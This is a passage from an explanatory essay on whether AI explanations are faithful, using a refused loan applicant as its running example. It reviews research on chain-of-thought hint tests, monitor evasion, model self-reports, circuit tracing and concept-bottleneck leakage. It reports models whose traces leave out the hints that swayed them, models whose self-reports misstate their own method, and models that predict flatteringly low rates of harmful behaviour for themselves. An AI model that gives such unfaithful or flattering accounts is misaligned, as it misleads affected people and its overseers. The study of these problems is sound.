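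Other language models couldn't reliably tell which steps were consequential either. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the smallest model's math traces were, and the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges with special training did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score on traces that ended in a correct one. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers, but a loan officer would be judging from the same text.

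They also combined their method with a hint test, using 100 accounts of everyday moral conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of these cases, the outcome was predictable before the model began its trace.

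A score of zero doesn't prove that a step was useless. If a model always works out the same sum, writing it down changes no probabilities, even though the answer depends on it. The experiments also used small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and the hint test used only the smallest.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, respond to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They think hint tests make traces look less faithful than they are, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful. A network computes many things in parallel, and any readable text can include only some of them. A trace can therefore leave out the hint but be accurate about the factors it includes, and a hint test will still label it unfaithful.

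To support this, they ran other tests on traces that had failed a hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 72% in one setting with a larger model, but in many other settings most answers stayed the same.

Their best evidence comes from splitting the effect of a hint into two parts. Let x be the question and c its trace, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the hint and the trace the model writes for it. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

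direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the trace written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the trace the model wrote under its influence. If the trace had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With the hint about a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. It was often about as large as the direct effect.

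Suppose a note in an applicant's file says that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes a trace that dwells on her debts and doesn't mention the note, then refuses her. If the same trace would have led to a refusal without the note, then it helped to cause the refusal, and "your debts were too high" is a true account of the last stage of the process. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the trace is causally relevant but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an incomplete trace needn't be false, but this one omits the note, which she would want to know about because it is her best ground for contesting the decision.

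They also tested whether the hint would turn up if the model wrote more traces. They generated 128 for each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention it. If n traces follow the hint and m of those mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. For one small model and the professor hint, this came close to 90% with 16 traces. The measure rises with k whenever any trace mentions the hint, though. If only 8 traces out of 128 did, the chance would be 6% for one trace and 67% for 16. The applicant gets a decision based on one trace, so the 6% is the figure that matters to her.

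In response to a similar objection, Zaman and Srivastava say that sampling more traces made little difference for some hints, such as data tags, so the measure does separate influences that a model sometimes mentions from those it almost never does. They also suspect that tight length limits cause many of the omissions. That doesn't fit well with the results of Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that models wrote longer traces when they didn't mention the hint.

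### Tasks that need a trace

A person who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper writes down her steps because she needs them to get the answer. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues similarly found that a language model's traces are more reliable when it can't do the task without them. A model could answer many of the questions in hint tests straight away, so those tests may provide little evidence about traces on harder tasks.

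Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's dependence on its trace varies with the task. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted a false step into each trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Continuations that followed the false step to a wrong answer |
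|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school math problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step. The researchers had altered numbers in the math traces but made other kinds of changes in the traces for other tasks, which might have explained the difference. So they also altered numbers in traces for much harder arithmetic, and the model followed 64.5% of the false steps. A second model showed the same pattern. A third, trained specifically for reasoning, followed fewer false steps in general.

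*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) reports a matching contrast inside a small network. A false step had a lasting effect on the network's internal state in hard cases and a brief one in easy cases. But the researchers classified a case as hard if a false step damaged the model's performance, which partly built this contrast into the experiment.

These results provide the strongest case for traces. On a hard enough task, the written steps help produce the answer, though the model can follow them and still be influenced by something in the prompt. Jia and Mu therefore conclude only that the text affects the answer, not that it describes what the network computed.

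### Scoring an application

The original scorecard takes one multiplication and a few additions and subtractions. A current language model can probably reach the right decision on a form that short without writing anything down. If the lender supplies no formula and only asks whether to approve the loan, the decision may not require a sequence of steps. *Ceiling of a Task* describes the extreme case, a task on which the model does just as well with the trace erased. The trace would then most resemble those for school math problems, where false steps hardly mattered, or those about moral conflicts, where a hint usually settled the outcome in advance.

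A complicated application might be different. If the applicant is self-employed and has three years of irregular income in two currencies, the model may need to convert and average the figures in writing. The trace would then probably show how it calculated her income, and she could check those lines for mistakes. But the model would still have to judge at the end whether that income was reliable enough, and it could do so in a single pass, influenced by factors that don't appear in the trace.

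A lender can't look up how often a given model's traces are faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI report some but use different methods. The lender would have to run tests on its own loan applications, for instance by deleting the trace or altering a step and checking whether the decision changes. It would need to repeat each test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

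The lender can test whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision by rerunning the application many times with only the postcode changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest a similar test for race. The test works whether or not the trace mentions postcodes.

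## Asking a model for its reasons and checking them against its internals

The applicant could also ask the language model why it refused her. Its reply would be a self-report, which, unlike a reasoning trace, comes too late to affect the decision.

To write the reply, the model processes the application, its own decision and her question. Its layers can retrieve information they computed while processing the application, so the reply might draw on whatever led to the refusal. But the model could also produce a plausible reply, and perhaps a correct one, from what it learned about credit in training, because large debts and missed payments like hers are common reasons for a lender to refuse someone.

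Philosophers say that people have "privileged access" to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from your face or what you tell them.

A test of self-reports needs to compare the model with an outsider, because a model can be right about itself without special access to its own internals. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could also work out the temperature, and reflecting on itself gave the first model no advantage.

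A report can also correctly identify what went into a decision but misstate the role it played. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about people, who may accurately describe what they considered but be mistaken about why they reached their conclusion. Psychologists can catch such mistakes when they have an independent record of the original choice. The equivalent for a language model would be a record of the calculation inside the network, and researchers have begun to recover parts of it.

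### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the network. One was approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where the model explained its method, and found that the same parts were involved.

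Barez and colleagues class this explanation as incomplete because the model left out its shortcuts. That seems too lenient. The model was right that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit, but it also described carrying a 1 where the traced calculation used a rough estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add using whatever internal method produced correct answers, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. A model that judges loan applications could likewise have learned what refusal letters usually contain without learning what its own refusals depend on.

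### Tracing a calculation

It is hard to read a language model's units directly because a single unit usually takes part in several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way around this, which the addition study used. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute network to reproduce the outputs of the original's units. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million parts, called features, and only a few are active on any given text.
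2. Name the features by reading passages on which each one is active. One might respond to Texas, another to state capitals.
3. Run a prompt through the substitute. It copies from the original how information moves between words, and adds correction terms wherever its own results differ. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the substitute has missed.
4. Draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer, delete the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings.
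5. Go back to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". The graph describes the substitute model, so without such interventions it would only be a hypothesis about Claude.

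A medical example comes closer to a loan decision. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. These features depended most on the pregnancy, then on the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. The graph therefore gave an explanation of an individual answer that ranked the inputs, included an intermediate conclusion and passed a test.

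For another patient, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote a confident list of reasons. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under two possible diagnoses or had been influenced by the danger of one of them.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model did. A trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph broadly, and longer to test that understanding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. A loan file could easily run to thousands of words. Anthropic has since released software for making such graphs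 of models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but a lender that only rents access to a closed model can't use it on that model.

### Models that report their own weights

The addition example shows that a self-report can be wrong, but not how often. To measure accuracy, researchers need decisions whose real basis they know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such decisions by giving models random preferences.

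They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each shopper. As in the lender's scorecard, an option's score was a weighted sum of its attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The training text didn't include the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to work out the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see those choices, the researchers asked them to state their weights.

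The table gives the correlation between stated and actual weights.

| Whose weights, and who reported them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reported by the original model without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, reported by the model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights for new shoppers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
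| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row represents an outsider, who could hardly guess random weights by common sense, so the models that had learned the weights must have been reporting something they acquired in training. But a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. After the models were trained on reports, the figure was about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, equivalent to 64% of the variation, so the models trained on reports came close.

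The last two rows are weaker evidence of access. The models chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean by guessing what he would like, and they could have guessed his weights the same way. Training may only have taught them to express such guesses better.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose tall ceilings might also have taught a model to describe itself as preferring them. The description would then be accurate without coming from the process it describes.

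### Whether the report and the decision share a cause

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for that connection. They trained models from the Qwen3 family on the same kind of choices. All of them learned to choose well, including the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of two mid-sized models tended to be the reverse of their actual preferences, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

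A better-tuned version of the largest model made good decisions long before it reported on them accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, none of it on reports, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

During that time, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network. The researchers suspect that it had to be available early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training and restricted training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

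They also compared the parts of a model that mattered for deciding with those that mattered for reporting. For this they created 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same shopper's choices. One model in each pair reported accurately and the other didn't, although both chose well. Using integrated gradients, the researchers gave every part they had added to a model an importance score for each task. If d is the list of scores for deciding and r the list for reporting, then

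similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

This measure is 1 if the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions for reporting and deciding. It averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, importance peaked at layer 38 for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, it peaked at layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for deciding, so their reports seem to have come from somewhere other than their decisions.

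The calculation doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it might one day help with reports that nobody can check. It can't yet show that a particular model's reports are accurate, let alone its explanation of a particular refusal. The scores of the two groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score isn't strong evidence against a model. They also point out that a model could report accurately through a process unconnected to its decisions. All the preferences in the experiment were sums of five weighted attributes, but a language model judging a whole loan file may not follow such a simple rule.

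### Noticing a planted thought

Researchers can also know what a model's internal state contains by putting something there themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers its units produce, while it read text in capital letters. He subtracted the activations for an ordinary text to get a pattern for "all caps", then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that someone might inject a thought, and asked it to say whether it noticed one.

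When Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it, so they can't have inferred it from their own text. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that other details in their descriptions may have been made up.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of what it had meant to write therefore depended on its internal state, but he could make that account false by altering the state.

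*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how detection works, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. With the standard prompt, the model never reported an injection when there was none. Before it was trained as an assistant, it gave such false alarms in 42.3% of cases without an injection, about as often as it reported real injections. The researchers traced the trained model's ability to detect injections to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off other features that would make the model answer "No". Adding one small set of trained numbers to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

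This is good evidence that a model's self-report can depend on what is happening inside it, and that training can strengthen that dependence. But detecting that someone has inserted the concept of bread is much simpler than identifying which of forty facts in a file changed a decision.

### Training on tested explanations

Madsen and colleagues describe the problem of rewarding explanations only for being convincing. Researchers can avoid this by testing the model and training it on the results.

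Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the end, such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. On new questions, the copy's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, was right 58.1% of the time after the same training, and Qwen3-8B without the training was right 8.9% of the time. The untrained model hardly ever predicted that a hint would change its answer.

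Here the outsider did clearly worse, which suggests that the copy used knowledge of its own workings. But the advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B described what that model's internal features responded to better than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B did, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same size, did about as well as the copy.

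Training a copy leaves the original's decisions unchanged, so a lender could keep its model and have the copy write the explanations. But the explanations would come from a separate model, as with any other outside post-hoc tool, and could still be wrong in a particular case.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes training the deciding model itself. For each factor in a prompt, let I be 1 if changing the factor flips the decision and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The model earns a reward when

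M = I

so it should learn to mention the factors that mattered and leave out the rest.

This is a much better target than plausibility, but it treats a feature as relevant only if changing that feature alone flips the decision. Under the scorecard with the extra penalty, our applicant scores 28 and needs 60. Changing her missed payments to zero gives 68 and flips the decision. Changing her debt ratio to the reference applicant's 30% gives only 58, so debt would count as irrelevant and the model would be rewarded for leaving it out, even though debt accounted for 20 of the 62 points between her and the reference applicant.

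The lender can also ask the model for a counterfactual, which it can check directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models rewrite an input so that their own decision would change, then runs the rewritten input to see whether the decision does change. It also measures how small the edit is and whether it involves the words that people consider relevant. As with any other counterfactual, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by introspection or by guessing.

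### Newer models and the outside observer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings "mixed". In one earlier comparison it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

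*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and had the models predict these rates for different situations. On average, the predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35.

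The newest models showed no significant improvement in predicting their own behaviour. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a gap of 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation.

These results are about tendencies across many situations, while our applicant wants to know about one decision. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference matters, because the facts behind a single answer may be present in the network while it produces that answer, but a rate over hundreds of answers isn't present in any one calculation. So a model could describe its tendencies badly and still report something true about a particular refusal. It would be unwise to assume that it does, because these models readily substituted general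 knowledge about AI for knowledge of themselves.

### Does training for self-report count as design?

A model trained to report its reasons is built to explain itself, in the sense that its developer has added a requirement that ordinary training lacks. But its report still fails Gao and colleagues' test for built-in explanations, because changing the report's wording doesn't change the decision. The report is a prediction about the model, and even if most such predictions are right, an applicant can't tell from her letter whether hers is.

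The large Qwen3 model's developers trained it to choose, and it gave fairly accurate reports of its preferences as a by-product. This counts against the view that only models designed to be explained can give faithful explanations. However, the researchers could tell that the reports were accurate only because they could measure the preferences independently. The experiment with frozen layers also suggests a middle way, in which developers make accurate reports more likely by controlling where a model stores what it learns, without training it on reports.

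Results on whether the skill transfers are less encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on random preferences improved a model's reports about its existing preferences, but every preference in the study had the same form, and they didn't test other kinds of decision. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found no broad transfer. Training on overall rates didn't improve predictions from specific questions, and training on single prompts didn't help with overall rates. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described their earlier behaviour.

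A lender would therefore have to train and test a model on its own loan decisions. It should also record each decision before asking for reasons, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can influence the decision. To check whether the reports are accurate, the lender would have to alter a sample of files and rerun the model on them. It could do the same with our applicant's file and send her the results instead of the self-report.

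Self-reports are still useful for deciding what to test. In a long file, the model might name an employment gap that no loan officer had thought to vary. The lender can test the gap the same way as a postcode, and tell the applicant if it affected the decision. Li and colleagues also see such reports as a fast first look that people must check with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

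## Models designed to explain themselves, and what the design costs

A lender that uses an opaque model has to keep checking its explanations against the model. It could avoid much of that work by choosing a model that must base its decisions on something a person can inspect, such as a few rules or a set of named scores. Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models when the stakes are high.

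### Rudin's case against opaque models

Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that always matched the model would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation is an approximation, so it must sometimes be wrong.
3. For high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes or past arrests, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
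4. Nobody should therefore use opaque models for those decisions.

"Matched" could mean that the explanation always gives the same output as the model, or that it also computes that output in the same way. An explanation that only matches the outputs can still give the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's example of race and re-arrest. But if a lender finds a scorecard that always agrees with its neural network, it can use the scorecard to make its decisions, and the scorecard's reasons will then be the actual reasons for them.

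The claim that other explanations must be wrong is fair when applied to LIME and other methods that imitate the model. Rudin points out that if an imitation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. But a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true, because it doesn't imitate the model.

Rudin even gives an example of a partial explanation that is true. Her imaginary lender refuses anyone who meets any of hundreds of conditions, such as having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition has a complete reason for her refusal and doesn't need to see the others. The lender can easily give her this reason only because of how it built the model. Proving that a few facts guarantee a refusal may be impractical with a large neural network, as Barceló and colleagues showed.

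Opaque models can therefore have some true explanations, and Rudin's conclusion depends mostly on her claim about accuracy.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Her main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors to calculate a defendant's risk. She compares it with a list of three rules and a default, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
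2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of true and false alarms. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm found the best possible list by this measure in under a minute.

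A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin supposes that people make an error in 1% of the entries on a COMPAS form. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A defendant can easily check his age and number of prior offences. He can also object to the rules themselves, which he couldn't do if the formula were secret. For instance, he might object that they predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record.

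However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a long, secret model was no more accurate than a short, public one, but it doesn't test readable models against the best opaque ones.

In 2018, FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data than by switching algorithms.

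This evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, so a lender today would have to repeat the comparison with current models and its own loans. Even a small difference in accuracy may matter, since one percentage point on 100,000 applications is 1,000 decisions. Rudin's policy proposal allows for this by prohibiting an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

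### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For a given set of data, let f* be the most accurate model anyone has found, and consider all the models that are nearly as good:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

A Rashomon set is the group of models that are about equally accurate on the same data. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set may be large, because a limited amount of data often can't distinguish between many different models. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which leads Rudin to suspect that large sets are common.

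This is a plausible hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular lender's data have a good readable model. And if several models are equally accurate, an applicant's result may depend on which one the lender picks. Suppose two scorecards are each right about 900 of 1,000 past borrowers. If they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 200 borrowers. Our applicant might fail one and pass the other. Her refusal letter could give the true reasons without mentioning that an equally accurate scorecard would have given her the loan. Rudin considers this choice of models an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

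Finding a good readable model can also be expensive. The extra restrictions make the search harder, and an expert in the field has to decide what counts as readable. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Newer algorithms can solve problems of moderate size in minutes, but many organisations have no analysts trained to use them. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model used for high-stakes decisions. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to replace a secret model with three rules that anyone can copy.

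Readable models are harder to build for photographs and free text, because a single pixel or word fragment means little. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for such data. Leonelli adds that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organisations could choose between a readable model and an opaque one, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli's view is too pessimistic for a loan form with three numbers, but it is right for a folder of letters and bank statements. For such material, researchers have tried to build a readable stage into the network.

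### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input into scores for named concepts and then makes its decision from those scores alone:

c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

Here x is the input, c the list of concept scores and y the output. The first part, φ, is usually an opaque neural network. The second part, ψ, can be as simple as a weighted sum. The developer needs training examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the outcome, and typically trains both parts to

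minimise Σ error(ψ(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σ error(φ(xᵢ), cᵢ)

so that the model gets both the outcomes and the concepts right.

Suppose a lender's network reads an applicant's letters and bank statements and gives three scores between 0 and 1. The lender then calculates

score = 50 + 30 × stable income − 20 × heavy debts − 40 × missed payments

and approves anyone who reaches 40. Our applicant gets 0.2 for stable income, 0.9 for heavy debts and 0.5 for missed payments, so her score is 50 + 6 − 18 − 20 = 18. She objects that she has earned about the same amount from self-employment for six years. The loan officer agrees and changes the first score to 1. The total is now 50 + 30 − 18 − 20 = 42, and she gets the loan.

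The design guarantees that the second calculation is correct and that changing a concept score changes the total by a known amount, but not that the 0.2 for stable income came from her income. The network that produced the 0.2 is as hard to interpret as any other.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Two other applicants both have unstable incomes, and the network gives one 0.1 and the other 0.4 for "stable income". Both scores are below 0.5, so a tester who rounds them will mark both as correct. But the difference changes the final sum by 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. If the network gives higher scores to people from certain postcodes, the postcode can affect the decision while being labelled "stable income".

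Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it by how much the model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for such a surplus in the standard test for these models, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts are features such as a curved beak or a red wing. When the researchers gave classifiers the features that a person had marked in each photograph, the best classifier identified the species only 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models commonly reach more than 70%. The human labels contain mistakes and miss some details, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit on the accuracy possible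 from the concepts, but the gap is too large to attribute to them without further evidence.

Part of the problem is that developers usually give every photograph of a species the same feature labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. These labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can score well above that only by recognising the species and inferring what such birds usually look like. A lender would make the same mistake if it labelled everyone in a postcode as having an unstable income because most people there do.

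To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area behind each score | Concept labels predicted correctly | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
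| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the concept scores carried about as much information about the bird species as the human labels did. Training the same model on concepts and species together, rather than on concepts alone, raised its accuracy in naming the species from 43% to 55% but lowered its accuracy in identifying the concepts, which are the bird's features, from 90.4% to 70.6%.

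Even the restricted model often based its scores on the wrong part of the photograph. When its developers used the same labels for every bird of a species, its scores for head features peaked near the head 80% of the time, but its scores for body features peaked near the body only 18% of the time. It often scored the body, wings and tail from the head, which is a good guide to the species. Using labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%.

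Some designs also let information bypass the concept scores. A concept embedding model gives the decision stage a list of numbers for each concept but shows a person only one score. In the audit, such a model identified 76.9% of species, while a simple classifier given only the visible scores identified 69.7%. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the visible score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly notice.

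Leakage also undermines corrections. If "stable income" partly stands for a good postcode, training has set its weight of 30 points to reflect both. A loan officer who changes an applicant's score to 1 because her income is stable also gives her credit for a postcode she doesn't live in. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that human corrections can make a leaking model less accurate.

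### Repairing the bottleneck

One fix is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the decision stage, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This would remove the 9-point difference between the two applicants with unstable incomes. Rounding doesn't help much, however, if the combination of rounded scores still identifies the case. In the bird audit, rounding a standard model's scores reduced the simple classifier's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

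*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes restricting which concepts may influence each other and the decision. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead models how the concepts depend on one another, and tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Because the shuffled labels no longer describe the right images, a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The new design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a "label-free" model leaked strongly.

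Other researchers compare how much a predicted concept and its true value reveal about the outcome. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the formula

leakageᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ* its true value and y the outcome. I measures how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and H(y) is the total uncertainty. A low result can be misleading, however. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on a measure of this kind and another design scored 0.002. The second model did so well because it predicted the outcome from the image without using its concepts.

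Removing all leakage usually reduces accuracy. Gao and colleagues explain in their survey that a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that the listed concepts don't capture. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be harmless or even necessary when the list is incomplete, but they want developers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. For a lender, the safer response to an incomplete list is to add the missing concept under its own name, so that the applicant can see it and object.

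### Typical parts and selected passages

Prototype networks make the intermediate stage a comparison with examples. During training, the network picks out parts of photographs that are typical of each category, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. It then scores a new photograph by adding up weighted similarities:

score for a species = Σ weight × similarity to a typical part

In an example that Rudin reproduces, the network identifies a clay-colored sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat, feathers and abdomen with those in training photographs. These comparisons are the actual basis of the decision. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

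A person can see which parts the network compared, but not why it found them similar, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. The highlighted area may also be misleading. Saralajew and colleagues note that features deep inside a network don't have to line up with the corresponding parts of the image, so a patch that seems to show the throat may depend on the rest of the bird.

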